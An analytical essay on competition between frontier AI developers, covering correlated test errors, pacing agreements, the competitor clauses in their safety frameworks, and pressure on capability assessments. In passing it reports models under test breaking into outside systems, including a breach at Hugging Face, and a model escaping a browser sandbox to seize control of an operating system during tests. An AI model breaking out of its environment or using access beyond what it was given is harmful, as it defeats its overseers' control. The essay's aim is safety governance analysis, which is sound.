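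In practice, developers' errors are probably correlated. Developers use similar tests and draw on the same small pool of weapons experts, so they may share blind spots. Each developer's miss rate is 10% in every row of the table. In the middle row, there is a 5% chance that a shared blind spot makes all five miss the danger, and their other errors are independent.

| Developers' errors | At least one misses | All five miss |
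| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 41% | 0.001% |
| Partly correlated | 28% | 5% |
| Perfectly correlated | 10% | 10% |

If one miss is enough for a disaster, correlated errors are safer because the misses happen together on fewer occasions. But if a developer that finds a danger warns the others, independent errors are much better because someone will almost always notice. Sharing test results is therefore more valuable when developers test in different ways.

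### When caution pays

Competition sometimes rewards caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. Once a few have done so, he reports, other companies almost always become much more interested in those practices. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

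Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but worries that candidates may praise a practice because they want the job, which would mislead other companies about its importance. The effect should be strongest for practices that outsiders can see. Customers can tell whether a developer publishes its safety tests, but not easily whether it has missed a dangerous capability. A bank also has much more reason to pay for a model that doesn't leak its data than for one that protects strangers from a pathogen.

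An accident at one company can also hurt all the others. Fortune (2026) reported that the summer's break-ins by models under test had alarmed the industry. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying more attention to safety would have a cost but was worth it to maintain confidence in US companies (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026).

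This gives a developer some reason to be careful, but less than if it bore the whole loss. Suppose a missed capability would lead to $20 billion of lost business, spread evenly over five developers. The developer responsible would lose $4 billion on top of the $1 billion it already expected to lose, which would lower its threshold from 75% to about 38%. If it bore the whole $20 billion, its threshold would be about 13%. Even the smaller reduction depends on the developer believing that its own caution would prevent the accident. If a rival is likely to cause one anyway, the developer gains less by being careful.

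Governments are a less dependable source of rewards. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found it had similar capabilities. When officials restrict both companies, neither can gain as much from the other's delay. But Anthropic had to suspend its two models even though it had already put stronger safeguards on them.

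Acting early can still benefit a company if the government then presses its rivals to follow, because those that do will take on some of the same burden. In September, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with the kind of access that employees have. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from later that month, encouraged similar steps across the industry.

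### Slowing down together

If every developer accepts the same delay, none can use it to take another's customers. In the flagship example, the developer's loss from a needless designation would fall from $3 billion to about $0.8 billion, and its threshold would fall from 75% to 44%. That is still far above society's threshold of 2%, because most of the harm from a missed capability falls on outsiders. To reach society's threshold, developers would have to agree on when to designate a model as well as on how long to wait.

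OpenAI's charter contains an early promise of this kind. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes the charter's commitment that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it.

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures and pointed out that the signatories wanted to prepare for a slowdown but weren't asking for one yet. By September there were 1,386 signatures. The request addressed a real obstacle, since no company can safely rely on its rivals to slow down if it can't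 check whether they have.

Amodei's September plan had three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei wrote that some of the other coordination would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. The evaluators address the problem of secrecy in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a firm that can't race unnoticed has less to gain from breaking an agreement.

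In November, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version immediately, as an experiment. The two periods give a rough idea of how long Anthropic thinks it can wait alone and how long it would accept waiting if its rivals had to wait too.

Critics think even the longer wait is far too short. Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock estimated the effect of a 60-day wait at about four months and the effect of a 14-day wait at 37 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared the offer to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*,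 Lifland (2026) argued that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the US lead over China, so a domestic slowdown probably wouldn't be enough. Amodei considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

OpenAI has concentrated on shared standards. In September, its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for compatible national and international standards, common measurements, and agreed ways of reporting incidents, with the United States in the lead. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, defends competition as a source of progress and choice but also proposes limits on how far AI should surpass people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks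 before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary. The proposal leaves the exact limits open, so it is too early to tell how much it would slow developers down.

Shared tests would make it harder for a developer to choose whichever test clears its model, but they could also give every developer the same blind spot. A standard that required some shared tests and let each company's evaluators design others would reduce that risk.

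Tan suggests making it less costly to lose the race. Under a "windfall clause", the winner would share its profits with the other players. In the $500 billion example above, giving the loser about 45% of the prize would be enough to stop either player from deploying before deployment was worthwhile for the two combined. But companies and countries would have to agree to this before they knew who would win, and then trust the winner to pay.

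### Do these plans protect incumbents?

Some critics suspect that the leading companies want a slowdown because they are ahead. In *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a blogger remarks that having competitors pause is convenient for a company taking in billions of dollars, since the revenue would continue. Fudenberg and Koh cite similar warnings that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits.

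This could happen even if everyone involved is sincere. Audits and evaluators cost roughly the same whether a company is large or small. A requirement that costs $50 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company with $50 billion in sales, but half the revenue of one with $100 million. A joint delay also leaves customers without an alternative supplier. If the delayed models turn out to be harmless, customers lose more than if only one company had delayed.

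Pacing doesn't have to favour the leader. In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh study, a firm that is behind develops at full speed until it catches up, and the leader often waits for it. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier. A law with the same wording would slow the leaders but not companies that were still catching up, although any audits the law required could still burden those companies.

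The suspicion is harder to dismiss when the largest companies write the rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are exploring a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees US brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they plan to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. Such a body could act faster than a legislature and would know more about the models. It could also set standards that its founders already meet and newcomers can't afford to meet, or avoid setting any that would be expensive for the founders.

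## The argument that one developer's caution changes nothing

A developer can have a better reason than profit for restricting its model less. If a rival is about to release an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, an attacker will get the same help either way, and the careful developer will have given up its position without preventing any harm. This is an argument about counterfactual impact, the difference a decision makes compared with what would have happened without it.

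### The argument in four steps

Set out in full, it runs as follows:

1. Rivals will soon offer the same dangerous capability with weaker safeguards.
2. One developer's designation therefore prevents little harm.
3. The designation still costs that developer in full, and the cost includes its influence over how safely everyone else builds AI.
4. So a developer should not bind itself to be cautious alone.

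Even a non-profit laboratory could accept every step of this argument. A developer persuaded by it counts all of the harm, including the large share that falls on other people, which the selfish developer in the earlier examples ignores, but concludes that its own caution would prevent little of it.

In a close race the two motives lead to the same decision, so outsiders can't tell from a single release which motive was behind it. But when a developer's lead is so long that nobody else can supply the capability, a public-spirited developer has strong reason to be careful, while a selfish one still ignores most of the harm. A public-spirited developer should also be willing to admit that its own model is dangerous, because the admission strengthens the case for rules that bind everyone.

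### How the argument moves the decision threshold

In the flagship example, a needless designation costs society $1 billion (F) and a missed capability costs it an extra $50 billion (M), so society's decision threshold is about 2%. If 90% of that extra harm would happen anyway through a rival's model, designation can prevent only $5 billion of it, and the threshold rises to 1/(1 + 5), or about 17%. A developer that puts the chance of danger at 10% should designate the model under the first threshold but not the second, even if it cares only about the public.

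But honest customers can switch to the rival too. If that cuts F to $0.3 billion, as in the earlier example, the threshold drops to about 6%. If the rival's model replaced 90% of the benefits as well as 90% of the harm, the threshold would be 2% again.

Lost influence raises the threshold again. Suppose that any designation, correct or not, costs the world $2 billion because a careful developer loses some influence over how the industry behaves. That adds $2 billion to the cost of a needless designation and takes $2 billion off the gain from a correct one.

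| Assumptions, each added to the last | F | M | Society's threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rivals have no effect | $1 billion | $50 billion | 2% |
| 90% of the harm would happen anyway | $1 billion | $5 billion | 17% |
| Most customers can switch to a rival | $0.3 billion | $5 billion | 6% |
| Any designation costs $2 billion of influence | $2.3 billion | $3 billion | 43% |

With the figures in the last row, a developer that cares only about the public behaves almost exactly like the purely selfish one, whose threshold was 44%. If the influence were worth more than $5 billion, no evidence of danger could justify a designation. The third step therefore matters at least as much as the first two, and it is much harder to measure.

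### Anthropic's competitor clauses

Anthropic's policy has always had an exception for careless rivals, though it was very narrow at first. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, the 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this to any case in which another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate.

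Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, went much further. It removed the description of Anthropic's policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It also divided safeguards into those Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its rivals do and those it recommends to the whole industry but won't promise to adopt alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would determine how fast the field moved, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

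Williams and Freund point out that the new policy reverses the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong future safeguards and could weaken them if its rivals fell short. It now begins with weaker ones and strengthens them if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The safeguards already in place did not change. The main loss was a promise of future security meant to stop hostile states from stealing a model's weights.

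An appendix to the policy sets out three commitments that depend on competitors. There, "highly capable" covers only a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI that has dramatically accelerated AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
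| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay if necessary |
| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first two commitments leave a large gap, because neither applies if Anthropic has one close competitor and that competitor is careless. Anthropic would then be neither clearly in the lead nor surrounded by careful rivals. This is the situation the argument is about, and probably the most likely one. By contrast, the company promises to maintain or improve the protections against biological weapons that it first gave Claude Opus 4, whatever anyone else does.

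Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it, and it writes in the current policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. Version 3.4, of July 2026, narrows the test for dramatic acceleration. A model doesn't count as highly capable on that ground if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes and overall progress stays constant. The first two commitments may therefore take effect later than a reader of the original policy would have expected.

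If Anthropic judges the industry's overall risk to be high but goes ahead partly because rivals would impose that risk anyway, it must also publish what it knows about those rivals' models and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the decision needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps to choose the board. The company could still use a bad argument, but these requirements make it easier for others to challenge.

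### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI added its competitor clause in April 2025. If another developer releases a model at the "High" or "Critical" level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in the same area. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists four conditions. The company must:

- rigorously confirm that the risk has changed,
- judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
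- acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Rivals' conduct can also affect the decision less conspicuously. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same capability threshold. The four conditions don't cover this ordinary assessment, so the group could accept a weaker safeguard because a similar model was already on the market, and the public might never learn that this was the deciding factor. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) make a broader complaint in the title of their paper, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*.

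The clause may not last much longer. In August, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the whole framework. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 announcement when the company designated Astra as its first "Critical" model on 1 September.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 recommends some safeguards for the whole industry, on the grounds that they benefit society much less if only one company adopts them. DeepMind warns that its own adoption of these safeguards may depend on what other developers do.

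All three companies apply the argument mainly to safeguards, not to the designation. This improves on step two, because a developer can designate a model honestly and then argue openly about how much protection is worthwhile. If the developer left the model undesignated because of its rivals, the public would lose both the warning and the safeguards.

### Would the harm really happen anyway?

The 90% figure is a strong assumption. Suppose the $50 billion of harm would build up evenly over two years, after which defences catch up. For 90% of it to happen anyway, an equally dangerous rival model would have to arrive within about ten weeks. If it took six months, designation would prevent a quarter of the harm, or $12.5 billion, and the threshold would be about 7%.

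Rivals' models are also imperfect substitutes. If the rival's model took six months to arrive and was 60% as dangerous, designation would prevent $27.5 billion of the harm and the threshold would fall to 3.5%. Such a gap can be small for routine tasks but matter a great deal to an attacker stuck on one difficult step.

A six-month head start is plausible, since Anthropic expected many rivals to match Mythos Preview within six to 12 months. But a head start is worth less where defences improve slowly. Better vaccines and stricter checks on orders for synthetic DNA may take years, and a delay that ends before they arrive mostly postpones the harm.

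The argument also depends on knowing how careful rivals are, which is difficult from outside. Anyone with an account can test whether a rival's model refuses a dangerous question, but it is much harder to learn how well the company monitors its users or protects its weights. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, cites this difficulty in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) as a reason not to make stronger promises about matching rivals. He notes that even the capabilities of rivals' models are often unclear, especially for models still in training or available only to employees.

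That is a fair objection to a promise such as "we will pause unless we can show that our competitors are careful". It also weakens the first step of the argument, because a company that can't tell whether its rivals are careful can't be confident that its own caution is futile. OpenAI's condition of rigorous confirmation handles this better, although OpenAI might almost never be able to use the clause if it took the condition literally.

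### When every developer reasons the same way

Two developers have equally dangerous models, and a release by either or both would cause the same $50 billion of harm. Each correctly expects the other to release, concludes that its own release adds no harm, and goes ahead. The differences the two developers made add up to zero, yet society has lost $50 billion.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes two people who shoot a third at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed him, so neither shooter made a difference. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it does no harm by itself. On this view, the two developers can't excuse themselves by citing each other's conduct.

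But Parfit doesn't blame everyone involved in a harm. In another of his cases, one person gives the victim a poison that will soon kill him painfully. A second person, knowing this, saves somebody else's life in a way that kills the victim immediately and painlessly. Parfit holds that only the poisoner has harmed the victim, because the second person would not have acted as he did if the victim had not been poisoned.

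OpenAI's clause, as written, resembles this second case because it applies only after a rival has released a dangerous model. A developer that lowers its safeguards because it predicts that a rival will do so is closer to the two shooters, particularly if the rival is making the same prediction about it. Anthropic is somewhere in between, because it rewrote its policy based on a prediction, but it withdrew promises about the future and kept its existing safeguards.

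How much harm "would happen anyway" depends partly on what each developer expects the other to do. If there is a 10% chance that the rival will hold back, one developer's caution prevents an expected $5 billion of harm, which gives the same 17% threshold as before. If the chance is 20%, it prevents an expected $10 billion, and the threshold is about 9%. Two public-spirited developers whose models each have a 10% chance of being dangerous would therefore both designate if each saw a 20% chance that the other would. If each saw only a 10% chance, neither would designate, and each would think the other's choice had proved it right.

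A published competitor clause can lead rivals to expect more caution or less. A company that promises to be careful if others are gives rivals a reason to hold back, which is the purpose of Anthropic's second commitment. But rivals have reason to expect little caution from a company that announces it won't hold back alone.

A related problem arises when each person's contribution to a harm is too small to notice. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who come across 100 villagers eating lunch. Each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, but by the end all the food is gone. Glover argues that each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm, even if his own thefts were imperceptible.

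OpenAI's second condition, that an adjustment must not "meaningfully" increase the overall risk, can be exploited in the same way. If several companies made ten adjustments between them, each raising the risk by a seemingly negligible 2%, the total increase would be about 22%. The condition would work better if developers measured the total increase from a fixed starting date instead of judging each adjustment against the one before.

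### One developer's influence on the others

Events after Anthropic published its first policy in 2023 cast doubt on the claim that one developer's caution changes nothing. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted them, and note that the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Some of those companies might have written policies anyway, since governments and researchers were also asking for them. Companies also give up much less by publishing a policy than by delaying a model, so the spread of policies doesn't show that rivals would copy a pause.

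Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) offers a way to put a value on this kind of influence. A butcher, for example, might order chickens in crates of 25. Most customers have no effect on how many the butcher orders, but every twenty-fifth sale triggers an order for 25 more. A customer who doesn't know which sale theirs will be should therefore expect to add, on average, one chicken to the butcher's orders.

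A legislature might behave similarly. Suppose it will require a safeguard once four of the five leading developers use it, and the law would prevent $20 billion of harm. If four of the developers each have an independent 50% chance of adopting the safeguard, there is a 25% chance that exactly three of them will, in which case the fifth developer's choice determines whether the law passes. The fifth developer's adoption would therefore prevent an expected $5 billion of harm through the law, in addition to the $5 billion it prevents directly. This doubles M and lowers the threshold from 17% to about 9%.

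Critics of Kagan, including the philosopher Mark Budolfson, reply that real supply chains have a lot of slack, so one shopper's chance of triggering an order can be far lower than one in 25. Legislatures may similarly ignore what companies do, or act only after a disaster. But officials closely watch each of the few leading AI developers, so one company's example should have far more influence than one shopper's purchase. Karnofsky thinks it is much easier, in the current political climate, for governments to require practices that companies have already adopted.

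The same influence is also the best argument for not falling behind. Amodei argues that a company can raise its rivals' standards more effectively when it leads the industry, though it can still do so to some extent from further back. But he concedes that leading also accelerates the field. A developer that cites its influence as a reason to keep going therefore has to subtract the harm it does by speeding everyone else up. The $2 billion in the table above should be net of that harm, and for some companies the result could be negative.

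### The dispute over Anthropic's rewrite

In his defence of version 3.0, Karnofsky accepts that pausing alone could be right in some circumstances. He objects to promising it years in advance, when nobody can specify those circumstances well. A badly chosen promise can divert a company's safety staff from more useful work, and it may later look so unreasonable that the company abandons it and discredits such policies in general.

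Karnofsky also distinguishes between safeguards that are difficult and those that are nearly impossible. The stricter protections for Opus 4 took a lot of work, but Anthropic managed them alone and at what it calls reasonable cost. Under the old policy, the next levels seemed to require protection against state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to have such protection ready by then without something like a pause, possibly for years.

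Karnofsky's most persuasive point is about cases where the level of risk is unclear. Anthropic's old policy would have required it to stop once it could no longer show that the risk was low, even though it might have had no convincing evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expected that a company pausing alone in that position would look alarmist, and that its rivals would gain investors and recruits. He doesn't regard the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, because he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would take advantage of a pause rather than join it. He also argues that the old rules put pressure on the company's own risk assessments.

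The critics reply that people make binding promises because they don't trust their future judgement under pressure. A flexible policy lets the company decide whether its rivals' carelessness excuses its own, just when it has most to gain from saying yes. Karnofsky acknowledges that vaguer policies leave more room for motivated reasoning, but thinks rigid ones do more damage.

Williams and Freund add that the promise to pause had value even if Anthropic was unlikely to keep it. Anthropic would have faced intense scrutiny for breaking it, but probably won't for publishing a report that admits to an unacceptable risk and then justifies the release. If Anthropic had kept the promise, the pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have prompted governments to act. They also worry that other companies will cite the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing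 anything in return. If that happens, the rewrite's effect on rivals could matter much more than its effect on Anthropic's own conduct.

Another complaint is that Anthropic's reasoning should have led it to campaign harder for regulation. One commenter on Karnofsky's post accused him of shirking responsibility on that question. Anthropic can answer this better now than it could in February, because Amodei has proposed legislation covering risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the pace of development.

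Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the rewrite fairly favourably. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, formally kept it but used the exception for careless rivals, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer dropping it, because using the exception would have rewarded the company for arguing that its contribution to the risk was small.

A fourth option was to promise a short pause of fixed length. This would have met most of Karnofsky's objections. The company would have known in advance roughly how far it could fall behind, and it could have reconsidered at the end if nobody else had slowed down. Williams and Freund suggest other modest promises, such as a minimum number of staff for safety goals or board approval for the most capable models.

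Events since then suggest that developers can tolerate a short pause. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. The delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. OpenAI had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it said put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*.

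Karnofsky predicted in February that no leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. These pauses don't refute him, since they were brief and Anthropic presented its recent steps as voluntary. But they show that leading developers can hold back for weeks without waiting for everyone else to agree. Amodei also wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. A company that fully accepted the four-step argument would have no reason to say that, because its rivals would carry on without it.

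A short pause wouldn't resolve the grey zone, however. Six weeks is long enough to retrain a filter or finish a round of automated tests, but the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues took almost eight months from start to publication, and its results were still ambiguous.

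## How a costly designation puts pressure on the assessment

The company that decides whether a model's estimated danger justifies a designation usually made the estimate too. Its staff designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. If a designation would be expensive, they have a reason to hope the model is harmless, and that hope can lead them to a lower estimate.

### How pressure differs from error and from a high threshold

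Pressure on the assessment differs from an honest error, in which testers try hard and the ability still doesn't show up. It also differs from openly choosing a high decision threshold. If a developer announces that it will designate a model only above a 44% chance of danger, outsiders can see the number and object to it. A developer under pressure can announce a strict 2% threshold and then, without anyone lying, estimate the chance at 1% because its staff stopped testing early or gave the model the benefit of the doubt.

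Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before testing. A thorough test catches 90% of dangerous models and never flags a harmless one, so a pass lowers the chance to about 1%. A hurried test catches only 40%, so a pass lowers it to about 6%. With society's threshold at 2%, as in the flagship example, passing the thorough test would justify an ordinary release, but passing the hurried one wouldn't. If the developer reports only that the model passed, outsiders can't tell which test it passed.

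### How an estimate can come out too low

Testers can miss some of what a model can do. If a model solves a task on 10% of its attempts, a single try will usually fail, while ten tries will produce at least one success about 65% of the time. In a 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, such as taking the best of several answers or asking the model to reason step by step. It thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low. This looks like an ordinary mistake rather than an attempt to avoid finding anything, because Anthropic also disclosed in the review that it had finished a round of tests three days late and that staff had used the time to improve these techniques.

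The choice of tests matters as well. Anthropic's policy originally specified tests in advance, but since October 2024 it has called for a general argument that a model is far enough from each capability threshold. Anthropic explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that fixed tests can miss new risks or be too conservative, and that its best tests change too often for the board to approve each one. Those are good reasons, but the change also lets staff decide which tests count after they have seen some of the results.

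A low estimate can stop a company from collecting the evidence that would correct it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, quoted by Constantin, said the company left the model that broke into Hugging Face unmonitored because it had underestimated what the model could do.

The pressure can also affect how staff read an ambiguous result. Suppose a test flags 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones. Staff accept every reassuring result, but they repeat the test after an alarming one and designate the model only if it is flagged again. If the two runs are independent, this raises the miss rate from 20% to 36% and cuts the false alarm rate from 20% to 4%. Checking a surprising result is normal scientific practice, and a developer could defend this procedure if it announced it as a rule. But if it repeats tests informally and still quotes the 20% miss rate, it has raised its decision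 threshold without disclosing the change.

Classification is becoming more ambiguous at the highest capability levels. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling out that a model had crossed it now required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

### Karnofsky's account of the pressure at Anthropic

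The most direct evidence of this pressure comes from Karnofsky's description of Anthropic's old policy, under which the company promised to pause if safeguards weren't ready. Staff knew that declaring a model over either of the two highest thresholds, one for advanced weapons development and the other for dramatically faster AI research, could do the company enormous damage. Karnofsky thought the public would gain little from such a declaration.

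He reports that staff felt very strong pressure to declare that their models lacked these capabilities and that their safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result, but he felt the pressure himself and wished it weren't there.

Karnofsky was arguing against the old rules, so it helped his case to describe how they distorted people's judgement, but the admission is awkward for his employer, which makes it more believable. His statement that no unreasonable calls resulted is weaker evidence. People under pressure have trouble noticing how it affects them, and a series of reasonable calls can still add up to a biased result. If five defensible judgements each lower the estimated risk by a fifth, a 6% chance becomes about 2%.

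The same policy had a much better effect at lower levels. Karnofsky credits it with getting people across the company to build strong filters against biological misuse, a requirement that was hard but possible to meet. The higher levels seemed to call for protection against state-backed attackers, which looked out of reach, so the requirement pushed staff to doubt the danger instead of building safeguards.

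### Changes to the rules

A developer can also change what counts as crossing a threshold, or what has to happen afterwards. Anthropic records several such revisions in its changelog, including these three.

| Date | What changed | Anthropic's reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 May 2025 | The security standard for designated models stopped covering theft by sophisticated insiders and by insiders working for a state. It had previously left out only the most sophisticated state-backed insiders | The main biological danger is many people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to come from a jailbreak than from theft, and few employees could steal a model |
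| 26 May 2026 | New wording for the threshold on designing new chemical and biological weapons | To match the threat of concern more closely |
| 8 July 2026 | AI tools that only offset a slowdown from other causes no longer count as a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress | Progress might then simply continue at the same pace, and the threshold is meant to catch the start of rapid self-improvement |

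The 2025 change came eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. It altered the safeguards but not the capability threshold, so it couldn't have helped the company avoid designating the model, and Anthropic did go on to designate it. If anything, the change made the designation less burdensome and so reduced the pressure against it. It also weakened protection against a skilled employee stealing the model. According to Karnofsky, staff had disagreed about whether the standard covered such employees, and he thought covering them would have been unrealistic in the time available.

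By then Anthropic had also dropped a 2023 promise to define its next level of safeguards before it reached the current one, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out. Anthropic replied that its 2023 policy was outdated and that the current one did define the capability thresholds for the next level. But the current policy still lacked the detailed warning tests that were part of the original promise. Anthropic had recorded the change in its March 2025 changelog, where it called the old approach needlessly complex.

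Anthropic revised its weapons threshold in May 2026, but it is hard to tell whether the new version is stricter. In March 2025, Anthropic had set the threshold at substantial help for a moderately resourced state programme. It now asks whether a model could stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, working with a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. Standing in for an expert sounds harder than giving substantial help, but the team is probably weaker than a state programme. Two weeks after the revision, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, which it placed below the new threshold.

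The July change is easier to classify, because it narrows the definition. Suppose AI progress would have slowed by half this year without AI tools, but the tools doubled it back to its old rate. Under the new wording this doesn't count, because the overall rate has to double. In Anthropic's illustration, if a normal year brings a ninefold increase in effective computing power, meeting the threshold would take about an 81-fold increase.

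The dates are very weak evidence of Anthropic's motives. A company that wanted to avoid a designation would revise a threshold as its models approached it, but an honest company would often do the same, because that is when its staff first find out that the wording doesn't work. A developer could settle much of the doubt by publishing how its latest model rates under both the old wording and the new, which would show whether the revision had changed a result.

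### OpenAI designates Astra

OpenAI also had strong reasons to avoid a costly finding, but it made one anyway. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of tests on its upcoming model Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules and extended its monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent.

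OpenAI requires safeguards for a "Critical" model even during development, so the finding was a burden from the first day. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards, which held up training that August, had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, though some of that was a response to the Hugging Face break-in.

The new monitoring is a continuing cost. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the cost of only the computing being monitored, so monitoring $100 million worth of computing would cost about another $20 million. False alarms can also interrupt work. After the most serious kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is false, and if they can't, they are supposed to pause the work.

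On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as "Critical", the first model it had placed at that level. Its testing is a good example of how to resist explaining a result away. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. A company that wanted to avoid the designation could have dismissed the score for that reason. OpenAI instead built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser to run commands on the computer and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

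The designation also burdened customers. OpenAI planned to give advanced cybersecurity access to a small group of testers first and to a wider group of defenders later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that the safeguards could mistakenly block legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

OpenAI was also rewriting its framework at the time, to cover training as well as release. But it designated Astra under the existing definition, so the rewrite didn't help it avoid the finding. In late September, while still working on the full framework, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which said structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) continues.

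Astra shows that a large commercial cost doesn't always prevent a designation, but that cost came mostly from a delay of weeks. On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run it had put on hold, and by 1 September it had concluded that its safeguards were good enough to release the model. At Anthropic, Karnofsky feared a pause that might last years. OpenAI also assessed those safeguards itself. If a company finds it easier to admit that a model is dangerous than to leave it unreleased, the pressure may shift to the assessment of whether the safeguards work.

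### Why a developer might designate against its commercial interest

Let G be what a developer would save by understating the danger, q the chance that someone finds out, and L what the developer would then lose. A developer that cares only about money gains from understating the danger when

G > qL.

In the flagship example with close rivals, a designation cost the developer $3 billion. If being caught understating the danger would cost it $10 billion, understating it pays only when the chance of being caught is below 30%.

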